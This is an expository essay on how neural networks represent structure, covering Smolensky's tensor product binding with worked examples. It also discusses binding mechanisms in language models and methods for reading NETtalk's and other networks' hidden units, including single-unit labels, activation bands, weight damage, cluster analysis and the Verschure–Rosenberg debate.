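Smolensky's *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (1990) presents work that he says began as a response to Fodor and Pylyshyn. It treats a structure as a set of roles, each with a filler. For a pair of sounds, the roles are "first" and "second", and the fillers are the sounds. Every filler and every role has a vector. Smolensky binds a filler to its role by multiplying each entry of one vector by each entry of the other. The table of products is the tensor product, written f ⊗ r. The sum of the tables for all the bindings represents the whole structure.

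Two-number vectors are enough to show how this works. The particular values are arbitrary:

/k/ = (2, 1)

/s/ = (1, 3)

first = (1, 1)

second = (1, −1)

Without roles, /k/ + /s/ equals (3, 4) in either order. Representing /k/ followed by /s/ starts with the two bindings. In each table below, the rows correspond to the filler's entries and the columns to the role's.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
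| /k/ ⊗ first, row 1 | 2 × 1 = 2 | 2 × 1 = 2 |
| /k/ ⊗ first, row 2 | 1 × 1 = 1 | 1 × 1 = 1 |
| /s/ ⊗ second, row 1 | 1 × 1 = 1 | 1 × −1 = −1 |
| /s/ ⊗ second, row 2 | 3 × 1 = 3 | 3 × −1 = −3 |

Adding the two bindings entry by entry gives the pattern for /k/ then /s/. The same procedure with the roles swapped gives the pattern for /s/ then /k/.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| /k/ then /s/, row 1 | 3 | 1 |
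| /k/ then /s/, row 2 | 4 | −2 |
| /s/ then /k/, row 1 | 3 | −1 |
| /s/ then /k/, row 2 | 4 | 2 |

The patterns for the two orders now differ, but only in column 2. Both roles have a 1 in their first entry, so column 1 is the plain sum, (3, 4), in either order.

To find out which sound is in first place, multiply each row by the vector for "first" and divide by that vector's squared length, which is 2. For the pattern of /k/ then /s/, this gives

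row 1: (3 × 1 + 1 × 1) / 2 = 2

row 2: (4 × 1 + (−2) × 1) / 2 = 1

The result is (2, 1), the vector for /k/. Using "second" instead gives (1, 3), which is /s/. The recovery is exact because the two role vectors are at right angles, so that first · second = 1 − 1 = 0 and the other binding drops out:

(/k/ ⊗ first + /s/ ⊗ second) · first = /k/ × 2 + /s/ × 0

Fillers can be recovered exactly even when the role vectors are not at right angles, provided that no role vector is a weighted sum of the others. Each filler is then read with a vector slightly different from its role vector. Role vectors made of two numbers can therefore support exact recovery for at most two roles, and adding a third makes the fillers interfere with one another.

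In a network, each entry of the table is the activation of one binding unit, so the number of binding units is the length of the filler vector times the length of the role vector. With two role units, NETtalk's 21 feature units would need 42 binding units. If the roles are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the binding units form two separate copies of the feature layer, one for each position. Smolensky notes that most earlier networks represented structure this way, as NETtalk does in its input layer. His method also covers cases in which every binding unit contributes to every position.

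Each feature is now tied to a position, so all four pairs of sounds from the earlier table have their own patterns. But the ambiguity can return when a single pattern has to hold more than one pair. Smolensky notes that the four strings ax, bx, ay and by can't all have independent patterns, however one represents the bindings. For example, the pattern for the final consonants of "box" and "apt" together would be the sum of /k/ and /p/ in first place and /s/ and /t/ in second. The pattern for "act" and "lips" would be the same sum. This ambiguity also arises with John, Mary, Bill and Sally if agent and patient are the only roles.

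The remedy is to use the method again, treating each whole pair as a filler and binding it to a role such as "first word" or "second word". With another two role units, the 42 binding units become 84. Each further level of nesting multiplies the number again, so deep structures require many units, but the number doesn't depend on how many different sentences the system might need to represent. A new word needs only its own vector to fill any role.

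### Whether the parts do any work

Tensor products resolve many of Fodor and Pylyshyn's objections. Different structures have different patterns, the number of units stays manageable, and a system that can bind John to "agent" and Mary to "patient" has what it needs to swap their roles. The vector for /k/ is the same in every structure, so the complaint that the representation of coffee changes with context doesn't apply to it.

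Fodor and McLaughlin object that the parts of a tensor product can't cause anything, because they aren't there. Aydede's *Language of Thought* quotes their stipulation that one expression is a Classical constituent of another only if it is physically present whenever the larger one is. Anyone who writes "John loves Mary", for example, has also written "Mary". But in the tensor product for /k/ then /s/, the only activations are 3, 1, 4 and −2, and the vector (2, 1) is not among them. In their view, only the binding units have causal effects, and the parts exist only in the theorist's description.

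The example gives this some support. We built the pattern from /k/ and /s/ with the roles (1, 1) and (1, −1), but it is also the sum of (3, 4) in the role (1, 0) and (1, −2) in the role (0, 1), and it can be split in infinitely many other ways. An investigator who found only these four activations in a trained network would have no reason to prefer one split to another.

The connections to the next layer might supply a reason. A unit there could receive input from the two binding units of row 1 through weights of ½ and ½. Its summed input would be 2 for /k/ then /s/, and 1 for /s/ then /k/, which is the first entry of the sound that comes first. Replacing the second sound would not change this input. A network with such weights does respond to the filler of the first role as such, although no group of its binding units has that filler as its pattern. Fodor and McLaughlin could still say,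 correctly, that the binding units are the real causes. But the split into /k/ and /s/ now lets us predict which changes to the pattern will affect the unit, while the alternative split into (3, 4) and (1, −2) gives no such simple prediction.

Guarini, in *Tensor Products and Split-Level Architecture*, defends Smolensky along these lines, arguing that connectionists can explain systematicity without implementing a Classical system. By 1997, Smolensky was describing vectors that encode Classical trees, the branching diagrams of sentence structure. Fodor (1997) was still unpersuaded, and wrote in the subtitle of *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)* that Smolensky's solution "still doesn't work". Part of the disagreement is about what needs explaining. A network doesn't have to use tensor products, so it might be able to represent "John loves Mary" but not "Mary loves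 John". A symbol machine could have the same limitation, since one could write a program whose rules accept "John" only as a subject. In both cases, the explanation has to include why the system is organised as it is.

### Binding in language models

Language models, networks trained to predict the next piece of a text, constantly have to solve the binding problem. After reading that Alice lives in France and Bob lives in Thailand, a model can usually answer correctly when asked where Bob lives. To find out how, Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, replaced activations inside LLaMA and Pythia models and observed which answers changed. They concluded that the larger models add a kind of tag, which they call a binding ID, to the activation patterns. Alice and France get matching tags, and Bob and Thailand get a different matching pair. When they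 altered the tags, the models paired the people with the wrong countries.

The model adds these tags rather than multiplying them. Adding would fail if the model stored everything in a single pattern, because the sum of Alice, France, Bob, Thailand and all their tags would be the same whoever lived where. It works because a language model keeps a separate activation pattern for each word or piece of a word, much as NETtalk's input layer does for each letter. Each tag stays with its own word, and the model can later retrieve the word whose tag matches.

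Later work found that such tags are only part of the explanation. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, studied nine models on ten binding tasks, using texts that listed many pairs, such as people and the foods they love. If the text says that Ann loves pie, and the question is who loves pie, a model might find the answer by the pair's position in the list, by the word "pie", or by a pointer that leads directly to "Ann". The researchers transplanted activations between texts designed so that each route would lead to a different answer. Position worked well for pairs near the beginning or end of a list but became unreliable in the middle, where the models relied more on the other two routes. A simple model that combined all three routes agreed with the language models' predictions 95% of the time.

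Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, found an arrangement closer to Smolensky's. They gave Llama-3-70B-Instruct short stories in which two characters each change the state of an object, sometimes without the other's knowledge, and asked what one of the characters believes. The model marks each character, object and state by its order of appearance. It then combines the marks for a matching character, object and state in the activation pattern of the state word, with each mark in its own small subspace, a limited set of directions. The subspaces serve as roles and the marks as fillers, so the bindings can share one pattern without being confused. An investigator who knew only which characters and objects were active in that pattern, and not which subspace held which mark, could not work out who believed what.

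## What single hidden units respond to

The simplest way to read a learned code is to examine one hidden unit at a time. An investigator runs many inputs through the trained network, records the unit's activation for each, and looks for something shared by the inputs that activate it strongly. If they are all vowels, the investigator calls the unit a vowel detector.

The inputs that leave a unit inactive matter too, since a unit that is active only for vowels may still be inactive for half of them. The choice of test inputs also matters. In NETtalk, "vowel" could mean a kind of letter or a kind of sound, and the two usually occur together. Telling which one a unit responds to would require cases where they differ, such as the final e in "gave", a vowel letter with no sound of its own, and the y in "happy", which stands for a vowel sound.

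### Hidden units in NETtalk

Sejnowski and Rosenberg inspected the standard network after training it on the 1,000 most common words. For each letter of each word, they drew the 80 hidden units as two rows of squares, with a larger white area for a more active unit. On average, about 16 of the 80 units (20%) were highly active for a given letter, and most of the others showed little or no activity. The code was therefore neither local, which would have activated only a few units, nor "holographic", their term for a code in which every unit takes some part in every pattern.

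Many hidden units were highly active only for certain letters, sounds, or letter-sound pairings. A few had one clear interpretation, such as a unit that responded only to vowels, but most took part in more than one regularity.

The 20% figure partly explains this. If a fifth of the units are highly active for an average letter, an average unit is highly active for a fifth of the letters. The most common letter in English, e, makes up only about an eighth of ordinary text, and the training words contained 79 pairings of letter and sound. A unit that responded to only one pairing couldn't be active nearly that often, so an average unit has to respond to several. Whether the unit has one interpretation or many depends on whether those pairings have something in common, as vowels do.

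Sejnowski and Rosenberg also trained networks from different random starting weights. They could understand some of the units in these networks, but they couldn't find units with the same function in different networks, even when they ignored how the units were numbered. The numbering is arbitrary, because swapping two hidden units along with all their connections leaves a network's output unchanged. Many different sets of weights did the task about equally well, and each could divide the work among the 80 units differently. The vowel unit is therefore a feature of one trained network, and a network may not need such a unit to pronounce English.

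### A network that learned two family trees

Some networks have hidden units that are much easier to read. Hinton (1986), in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, trained a network on the relationships within two families, one English and one Italian. Each family had 12 people, and the two family trees had the same shape. Given a person and a relationship, the network had to activate the output units for everyone who fitted. For Colin and "has-aunt", those were the units for both of his aunts.

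| Layer | Units | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 24 for people, 12 for relationships | local |
| Second | 6 for the person, 6 for the relationship | learned |
| Third | 12 | learned |
| Fourth | 6 | learned |
| Output | 24 for people | local |

The two trees contain 104 facts of this kind. Hinton trained the network on 100 of them and tested it on the other four. He did this twice, starting from different random weights. The network got all four right in one run and three in the other.

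The six second-layer units for the person are unusually easy to inspect because only one of the 24 person inputs is on at a time. A unit's response to Colin, for example, depends only on the weight from Colin's input unit and a threshold that is the same for everyone. The unit's 24 weights therefore describe its responses completely. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, print these weights and label three of the six units. Unit 1 mainly separates English people from Italians. Unit 2 indicates a person's generation, with an intermediate activation for the middle generation, and unit 6 indicates the branch of the family.

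The designers hadn't supplied any of these features. Each person had a separate input unit, so the input code made every pair of people equally different. But the network had only six units to represent 24 people, and the two trees had the same shape. By using one unit mainly for nationality, it could use most of the others in the same way for both families. An English person and their Italian counterpart therefore had very similar patterns, which helped the network apply what it learned about one family to the other.

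None of the six units indicated whether the person was male or female. Hinton suggests this is because relationship words like "father" and "niece" already determine the sex of the answer. One of the six relationship units encoded only that. If the list had included "spouse", the first person's sex would have been useful to represent. Inspecting single units can therefore miss an obvious property of the inputs when that property isn't useful for the task.

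A small, regular task makes readable units more likely and their labels easier to check. In the family-tree task, an investigator can check every unit's response to all 24 people. NETtalk's seven-character window has 29^7 possible contents, about 17 billion. Most never occur in English, but too many do for anyone to list a unit's response to each. English spelling also has many exceptions, while the family trees follow the same few rules throughout.

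Hinton also made the weights easier to read by shrinking each one by 0.2% after every change. With this "weight decay", a weight stayed large only if it kept helping to reduce the error. The network could learn the training facts in 573 passes without decay, but the weights Hinton interpreted came from a run of 1,500 passes with it.

Hinton was careful about what the labels meant, even for units this easy to read. To avoid "awkward questions" about whether a network understands what "old" means, he proposed listing the people for whom a unit is active. Each unit then divides the people into two sets, and the division is useful if it makes the regularities of the task easy to express. This describes what the unit correlates with and how it is useful, but leaves open the question of its content.

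### Building a pattern's content from its units

Some researchers go further and read a whole hidden pattern by combining the labels of its active units. On this reading, Colin's pattern would mean something like "English, youngest generation, this branch of the family". This relies on what Shea calls the microfeatural assumption, that each unit has its own content and the pattern combines these contents, weighted by how active each unit is. Shea thinks researchers make this assumption because they read hidden layers the way they read output layers.

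The assumption is largely true of NETtalk's output layer because of the designers' feature table. A hidden layer has no such table, and Shea thinks the assumption fails there for several reasons.

One consequence of assigning content to single hidden units is that the contents become long disjunctions. A hidden unit in a spelling network might respond to a soft c, a silent e and the a of "gave", and a pattern of 16 such units would have a content unlike any ordinary belief. Some philosophers have argued that if the mind works like a connectionist network, it doesn't contain beliefs as we normally understand them. Shea sees the strange contents as a sign that these philosophers have picked the wrong vehicles.

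Adding or removing a single unit would also change the content of every pattern in the layer. Different networks trained on the same task would rarely share contents, as the failure to match units between NETtalk networks suggests, so the contents could not explain what successful networks have in common.

Shea also doubts that the assumption can explain how a network gets new inputs right. This objection is less convincing, because Hinton describes how single-unit contents could explain it. Suppose one second-layer unit is active for old people, and a later unit becomes active when the first person is old and the relationship requires two people of the same age, as "has-husband" does in these conventional families. The later unit can then activate a unit that stands for "old" in the answer. If the network learns enough about a new person, Jane, to activate the first unit, it will also activate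 the "old" unit for her husband. Hinton calls this a micro-inference, and it explains how the network can answer correctly about a person outside the training set. However, the explanation needs units with usable labels, and NETtalk has few of those. Shea assigns contents to clusters of hidden patterns rather than to units.

### Bands of activation

The philosopher István Berkeley and the psychologist Michael Dawson continued to read single units, but they looked at the whole range of a unit's activations, not only the high ones. They worked with "value units", whose activation is highest at one summed input and falls off in a bell curve on either side. *What the #$*%! is a Subsymbol?* (Berkeley, 2000) describes the method. After training, the investigator runs every training input through the network again and plots each hidden unit's activations as dots along a line. With value units, the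 dots often fall into separate bands. The investigator then looks for "definite features", which are input units that have the same value throughout a band, or pairs of input units that are always equal or always opposite within it.

Berkeley and his colleagues applied this method to a network with ten hidden units that classified 576 short logical arguments by type and validity. Hidden unit 8's activations fell into three bands, one for each logical connective that could appear in the first premise.

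| Number of arguments | Mean activation of unit 8 | Connective |
|---|---|---|
| 192 | 0.03 | or |
| 192 | 0.11 | if … then |
| 192 | 0.82 | not both … and |

Someone who looked only at the inputs that strongly activated this unit would call it a detector for "not both … and" and miss that it also separates the other two connectives. But the gap between 0.03 and 0.11 affects the network's output only if later units respond differently to the two values, and the bands alone can't show whether they do.

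Berkeley acknowledges that unit 8 wasn't typical. In unit 3, for example, 456 of the 576 arguments fell into a band near zero with no definite features, and the other bands reflected complicated relations between the letters in the premises and the conclusion. The clearest link to a rule of logic involved all ten units in the layer. On each unit, every valid argument of the form "if A then B; A; therefore B" fell into a single band, so the network's counterpart of the rule was a combination of ten bands.

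Smolensky called the activity of single units "subsymbolic" because it takes many units to represent what one symbol represents in a conventional program. Berkeley replied that the activations of unit 8 stand for something recognisable, a connective, and so count as symbols on a broad definition of the word. In *Coarse Coding in Value Unit Networks*, Piercey and Dawson (1999) called the conclusion of a 1997 version of this argument premature. They said such clear bands were rare in value-unit networks, and they used a larger version of Hinton's family task to show what bands usually look like.

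Their network answered 312 questions about six families with the same tree. Two of its six hidden units indicated which family a question was about. The other four had bands that are harder to describe. One band contained 36 questions, which asked either for the son of a particular couple in the oldest generation or for the aunts or uncles of someone in the youngest. Another contained the 156 questions that asked for a nephew, uncle, brother, father, son or husband, which are simply the questions whose answer is male. Some disjunctive labels may therefore reflect the terms an investigator uses to describe the inputs, and better terms would remove them. The band of sons, aunts and uncles has no such obvious name.

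In this network, only a combination of units identified the person in the answer. For the question "Who is Victoria's father?", one unit's activation fell in a band for questions about the mother or father of a woman in Victoria's place in the tree, and another's fell in the band for male answers. Together these two units identified her father's place in the tree, while the two family units identified the family. This is coarse coding, as with the dots on a plane. Piercey and Dawson argue that even a band with a clear label works this way, so the network doesn't combine its bands as a conventional program combines symbols.

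Shea regards the band method as a limited form of cluster analysis that groups patterns along one unit's axis at a time. It works when the groups line up with single units. If two units respond almost identically to the same inputs, he thinks they are better treated together. Researchers designed the method for value units, so NETtalk's sigmoid units might not show clear bands.

### Damage to the weights

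Sejnowski and Rosenberg tested how much a trained network depended on its exact weights by adding a random amount between −0.5 and 0.5 to each one. This had little effect on performance, even though the average change was 0.25 and the average size of a weight was only 0.8. Larger changes made performance decline gradually. After damage of up to 1.2 per weight, retraining improved performance much faster than the original training had from the same level.

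A rough calculation shows why the smaller changes did so little. A hidden unit adds up seven weights and a threshold. A random error between −0.5 and 0.5 has a typical size of about 0.29, and eight independent errors partly cancel, so the total is typically off by

0.29 × √8 ≈ 0.8

If the unit's summed input is 3, its activation falls from 0.95 to about 0.90 when the sum drops by 0.8. With a sum of 0, it would fall from 0.5 to about 0.31. Most of NETtalk's hidden units were either highly active or nearly silent for a given letter, and such units change the least. The best-guess rule also corrects some of the remaining error at the output.

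Sejnowski and Rosenberg concluded that no single unit or connection was essential. This is evidence of redundancy, but it doesn't tell us what any unit represents. Redundant units can have perfectly clear readings. Hinton points out that weight decay sometimes leads two units to develop nearly the same weights, each half the size that one unit alone would need, because the sum of squared weights is then smaller:

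(w/2)² + (w/2)² = w²/2

If two units both indicated nationality, the network might cope with losing either, and both would still be easy to label. A network could be just as robust if none of its units could be labeled. The NETtalk test also changed every weight at once, so it couldn't distinguish one unit's role from another's.

Sejnowski and Rosenberg used the damage results to estimate how much the network could store. Errors of about 0.25 in the weights were harmless, so they put the information needed at about 4 bits per weight, or about 80,000 bits for the whole network. The dictionary of 20,012 words needed nearly 2,000,000 bits, so a network of this size could not have memorised it. But the network whose hidden units they inspected was trained on only 1,000 words, which would need about 100,000 bits at the same rate. The estimate therefore doesn't rule out that some of those units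 helped to store particular words.

### What the hidden layer is needed for

On those 1,000 words, a network without hidden units achieves 82% accuracy, and the hidden layer raises this by only 13 percentage points. But the standard network has no direct connections from input to output, so its hidden units also have to carry the information for everything the simpler network could do.

This includes more than fixed pairings of letters and sounds. For example, c usually stands for a velar stop before a but not before e. Suppose the velar output unit receives a weight of 6 from a k in the middle of the window, 2 from a c and −6 from a t. An e in the next position contributes −4, and an a contributes nothing.

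| Middle letter and next letter | Summed input to the velar unit | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| k, e | 6 − 4 = 2 | 0.88 |
| c, a | 2 + 0 = 2 | 0.88 |
| c, e | 2 − 4 = −2 | 0.12 |
| t, a | −6 + 0 = −6 | less than 0.01 |

These direct connections handle both versions of c, but they fail when the effects of the letters don't simply add up. Suppose a feature should be on for letter A before X and for letter B before Y, but off for A before Y and for B before X. The two "on" cases together contain the same four contributions as the two "off" cases, so no weights can put all four summed inputs on the correct side of a threshold. A hidden unit that responds specifically to A before X can solve the problem.

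Finding a hidden unit for hard c therefore helps explain how this network pronounces c, but not why it does better than a network without hidden units. To explain the extra 13 points, an investigator would need to find units that respond to combinations of letters whose joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects, and to show that the output depends on those units.

### Neurons in language models

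Researchers who study language models usually call a single unit a neuron, and they face the same difficulty that Sejnowski and Rosenberg described. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) uses "polysemanticity" to mean that individual neurons are active in contexts too different in meaning for a single explanation to cover. One proposed cause is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons. Many researchers now look for features spread across neurons instead of trying to label individual neurons.

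This describes a common pattern and doesn't give the proportion of neurons with one clear reading. That proportion would depend on which labels researchers allow. For example, the unit that Piercey and Dawson found for male answers has one reading if "male" is an allowed label, and six if the only labels are the names of relationships.

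## Grouping hidden patterns, and where the groups come from

Sejnowski and Rosenberg could not match single hidden units between their trained networks, but had more success comparing whole activation patterns. The distance between two patterns measures how differently the hidden layer responds to two inputs, and it stays the same however the units are numbered. Cluster analysis uses these distances to sort patterns into groups, and in NETtalk the groups matched familiar classes of speech sound.

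### Seventy-nine average patterns

The analysis started from pairs of a letter and its sound. The c of "cat" and the c of "city" belong to different pairs, and so do a /k/ spelled with c and a /k/ spelled with k. For each of the 79 pairs in the training words, Sejnowski and Rosenberg averaged the activation of every hidden unit over all the places where the pair occurred. They then measured the Euclidean distance between every two of these average patterns:

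d(x, y) = √((x₁ − y₁)² + (x₂ − y₂)² + … + (x₈₀ − y₈₀)²)

Hierarchical clustering turns such distances into a tree. It starts with each pattern in its own group, merges the two closest groups, and repeats this until only one group is left. Once groups have several members, the method needs a rule for measuring the distance between them. Sejnowski and Rosenberg used complete linkage, which takes the largest distance between a member of one group and a member of the other. The tree shows which groups merged and at what distance. Patterns that merge early are close together, and the last merge joins the two groups that make up the whole set.

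In NETtalk, this last division separated the vowels completely from the consonants. Among the vowels, the next most important factor was the letter, so different sounds of the same letter tended to be grouped together. The grouping of the consonants was mixed and depended more on how similar they sound.

Sejnowski and Rosenberg repeated the procedure on three networks that had started from different random weights. The trained weights were completely different, but the trees had the same hierarchies, with only some details differing. The groups were therefore not an accident of the starting weights. But all three networks used the same input and output codes, so the repetition does not show whether the groups came from learning, from English or from the designers.

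### Four patterns and two trees

Suppose that a layer has three hidden units, and that an investigator has averaged its patterns for four pairs. The numbers are invented.

| Letter and word | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a in "bat" | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| e in "bet" | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| t in "test" | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| d in "deb" | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The next table gives the distance between each pair of patterns, first by the Euclidean formula and then by another common measure, 1 − r. The correlation between the two patterns, r, is 1 if they rise and fall together across the units and −1 if one rises exactly where the other falls.

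| Patterns | Euclidean distance | 1 − r |
|---|---|---|
| a and e | 0.28 | 2.00 |
| t and d | 0.36 | 1.98 |
| e and d | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| a and t | 1.04 | 0.00 |
| a and d | 1.04 | 1.98 |
| e and t | 1.08 | 2.00 |

Clustering by Euclidean distance merges a and e first, at 0.28, and then t and d, at 0.36. Complete linkage joins the two groups at 1.08, the distance between e and t, so the tree separates vowels from consonants. Clustering by 1 − r merges a with t first and then e with d, so each group has one vowel and one consonant. Both trees are correct. All three units are more active for the vowels, which affects Euclidean distance, but correlation depends only on a pattern's shape, not its overall level.

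The method also returns a tree for patterns that have no groups. Even among four random patterns, two will be closest, and the method will merge them. The merge distances help distinguish real groups from arbitrary ones. In the Euclidean tree, the last merge happens at three times the distance of the one before. If the three merges had come at 0.98, 1.04 and 1.08, the tree could have had the same branches, but they would have been very weak evidence of groups.

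The investigator chooses the categories before any averaging or clustering. Sejnowski and Rosenberg presented their averages as a test of whether the hidden layer was organised mainly by letter-sound pairs. However, averaging over a pair removes all the variation within it, including any effect of the neighbouring letters. A tree of 79 averages can therefore show how the pairs are related, but not whether the layer groups its patterns by pair. The average may also be a pattern that never occurs. For example, if a unit has an activation of 0.9 in half of a pair's contexts and 0.1 in the other half, its average is 0.5.

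These choices limit what the tree means, but they don't explain the split between vowels and consonants. The merging procedure uses only the activations and has no information about which pairs are vowels. It always produces a tree, but it would be very unlikely to separate all the vowels from all the consonants if their patterns did not differ systematically.

### Verschure's objection

The difference could still have come from the output code. Supporters of Smolensky's "subsymbolic" approach had presented NETtalk as a leading example of recognisable categories emerging from many simple units. Verschure (1992), in *Taking Connectionism Seriously*, argued that Sejnowski and Rosenberg had put the distinction into the network themselves from the start.

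He sorted the phonemes in NETtalk's appendix into vowels and consonants and counted the features in their codes. "Tensed" appears in nine vowel codes and no consonant codes, while "voiced" appears in 21 consonant codes and one vowel code. By his count, the features that code about 95% of the vowels code only about 5% of the consonants, and vice versa. He described the exercise as circular because the designers first describe a task in symbols, such as articulatory features, and translate these into activation patterns. The network learns to separate different patterns and group similar ones. The designers then interpret the groups in symbolic terms and mistake them for something the network produced.

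In *Connectionist explanation*, a longer chapter, Verschure applies this to the three networks with matching trees. He argues that different starting weights lead to the same groups because every network has to produce the same target patterns. If so, the match between the trees is not evidence that the networks discovered anything.

His count exaggerates how separate the codes are because he counted feature names instead of units. He lists "labial" and "front 1" as different features, but they name the same output unit, which is on in the codes for eight consonants and five vowels. The consonant /b/ shares this unit with the vowel /i/ but shares no feature units with the consonant /s/, so if we compare only the feature units, /b/ is closer to /i/ (cosine 0.33) than to /s/ (cosine 0).

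But Verschure could have found better evidence in the five output units for stress and syllable boundaries. Two of these mark the level of stress and are used only for vowels. For all other letters, two different units mark the direction of the stressed vowel. These four units alone distinguish vowels from consonants. When we include them, /b/ becomes slightly closer to /s/ (0.29, if both come before the vowel) than to /i/ (at most 0.25). The targets therefore do distinguish vowels from consonants, and they push the hidden patterns of the two groups apart.

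Verschure also objects to a sentence in which Sejnowski and Rosenberg appear to deny this. They describe the network as starting out "without considerable 'innate' knowledge in the form of input and output representations" that the experimenters chose, "but with no knowledge specific for English". The "but" makes sense only if "without" should be "with", so the sentence probably contains a misprint. Sejnowski and Rosenberg probably agreed with Verschure that they had built in a good deal of knowledge.

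Verschure also cites a network that Gorman and Sejnowski trained to distinguish the sonar echoes of metal cylinders from those of rocks. It reached 99.8% accuracy with 24 hidden units. Its inputs were sound spectra, which nobody had divided into named features, and Gorman and Sejnowski found that they couldn't describe its hidden units as simple feature detectors. Verschure concludes that nameable groups appear only when the designers have already described the task in names. The two networks differ in too many other ways for this comparison to be strong evidence. A fairer test would keep NETtalk's task and remove the feature code.

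### Rosenberg's network without features

Rosenberg had published such a test in 1987, using his version of NETtalk with one output unit per phoneme and none for features or stress. After ten training passes through 16,000 dictionary words, the network got 92% of the phonemes and 56% of whole words right. On 1,000 words that were not in the training set, it got 90% of the phonemes and 49% of whole words right.

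He recorded the hidden layer while the network read the new words. For each of 48 phonemes, he averaged the patterns from the windows where that phoneme was the correct answer. He left out the roughly one-tenth of windows that the network got wrong, though including them made little difference. He then calculated the correlation, r, between each pair of averages and clustered the phonemes using 1 − r as the distance. The distance between two groups was the average over all pairs with one member from each group. Complete linkage gave similar results.

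The first division was again between vowels and consonants. One branch contained only vowels, and the other contained consonants, with two exceptions. Verschure's explanation can't account for this tree, because no output unit in the network stands for anything vowels have in common.

Within the two groups, the results differed from the standard network's. Most of the consonants grouped by letter. /t/ was with the "th" of "thin", the "th" of "this", the "ch" of "chin" and the "sh" of "shin", all sounds that the letter t can represent, as it does the "sh" sound in "nation". /p/ was with /f/, presumably because of the spelling "ph", and /g/ was with the sound at the start of "gin". In the standard network, where similar sounds have similar target codes, the consonants had grouped more by sound. Verschure therefore seems to have been right about this part of the tree, though the two analyses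 also used different training words, categories and distance measures, so the comparison isn't perfect.

More surprisingly, the vowels divided into front vowels, such as those of "Pete" and "bet", and back vowels, such as those of "lute" and "father". The central vowels split off from the back group, and the next divisions followed tongue height. Rosenberg's network had no information about mouths or tongues, but its hidden layer appeared to group the vowels by the same features phoneticians use.

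Rosenberg measured how good the arrangement was using factor analysis, a method for finding a few underlying quantities, called factors, that account for the correlations among many variables. He applied it to ten vowels, leaving out diphthongs because the tongue moves during them. Three factors accounted for 68% of the variance. The first was most strongly associated with the low vowels of "bought", "father" and "bat", the second with the back vowels of "lute" and "book", and the third with the front vowels of "Pete" and "bit". The third was also strongly associated with the first vowel of "about", which doesn't fit because it is a central vowel.

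Rosenberg then used linear regression to fit weighted sums of the three factors to textbook values for each vowel's place and height. The correlation between the fitted and textbook values was 0.96 for both.

These figures are less impressive than they look, because three adjustable weights can fit ten points fairly well by luck. If k predictors have nothing to do with the values at n points, the expected squared correlation is

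expected r² = k / (n − 1)

With three predictors and ten vowels, the squared correlation expected by chance is 3/9, so factors unrelated to tongue position would typically give a correlation of about 0.58. The actual fits are much better, and Rosenberg's significance tests, which account for the number of predictors, give p < 0.001 for place and p < 0.005 for height.

### The order in English spelling

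Rosenberg next asked why a network trained on spelling would arrange vowels by tongue position. He counted how often each of the ten vowels corresponds to each letter in the dictionary. The table gives his percentages, rounded.

| Vowel | a | e | i | o | u | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Pete" | 0 | 35 | 25 | 0 | 0 | 39 |
| "bit" | 2 | 18 | 77 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| "bet" | 6 | 94 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
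| "bat" | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "about" | 25 | 15 | 21 | 26 | 14 | 1 |
| "but" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 94 | 0 |
| "father" | 33 | 1 | 0 | 67 | 0 | 0 |
| "bought" | 42 | 0 | 0 | 58 | 0 | 0 |
| "lute" | 0 | 4 | 0 | 46 | 51 | 0 |
| "book" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 0 |

Vowels made in similar places in the mouth tend to share letters. The vowels in "lute" and "book" have almost the same row in the table, as do those in "father" and "bought", while those in "Pete" and "bit" are both spelled mainly with e, i and y. When Rosenberg ran the same kind of factor analysis and regression on this table, four factors accounted for 89% of the variance and predicted place of articulation almost as well as the hidden layer did.

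He also analysed the network's errors by recording how often it gave each possible answer for each phoneme. He treated phonemes as similar if the network gave a similar pattern of answers for them. The network rarely confused consonants, apart from a few pairs such as the two "th" sounds. It confused vowels more often, and its errors again divided them roughly into front, back and non-high groups.

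| Data on the ten vowels | Factors | r for place | r for height | r expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden patterns | 3 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.58 |
| Spelling | 4 | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| Errors | 4 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.67 |

The fit between spelling and place is unlikely to be due to chance. Rosenberg prints p < 0.001 for it, though the F statistic he reports gives a p-value of about 0.008. His fit for height isn't significant, with a p-value of about 0.22. Both fits for errors are just short of significant, with p-values of about 0.08 and 0.11.

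The front-to-back order in the hidden layer was therefore already largely present in the relation between single letters and sounds. A network could produce this order by giving similar hidden patterns to vowels with similar spellings, without representing anything about the tongue. Height is less clear. Rosenberg suggests that predicting it takes several letters, and that a network that saw only one letter at a time should have more trouble learning it. In that case, the hidden layer would have learned something about height that single letters don't provide, but with ten vowels, the difference between 0.96 and 0.79 is weak evidence.

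The network's errors don't show where the groups come from either. If the network treats vowels as similar because of tongue position, it should confuse vowels with neighbouring tongue positions. But a network that relied too much on the middle letter would confuse vowels that share a spelling, and those mostly have neighbouring tongue positions too.

Spelling may also help explain the split between vowels and consonants, because the two classes rarely share a letter. That can't be the whole reason, since /m/ and /g/ don't share letters either and still fall on the same side. The other six letters in the window may contribute. Consonants often stand next to vowel letters, so averaged over many words, the surroundings of an m and a g will be more alike than those of an m and an a. Neither Rosenberg nor his earlier paper with Sejnowski reports a tree for an untrained network, which would have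 been a useful comparison. Even with random weights, a given middle letter always makes the same contribution to a hidden unit's summed input, so the averages for different sounds of that letter would tend to be close together before any training.

Verschure recommended analysing the coded examples directly, instead of training a network on them and analysing that. Rosenberg's table is an analysis of this kind, although he thought of making it only after seeing the hidden layer. As far as he knew, nobody had described the pattern in English spelling before, and he suggested that it helps people guess how to spell a word by sounding it out. Verschure accepted that networks can help find unexpected regularities in this way, but objected to treating those regularities as the network's own creation.

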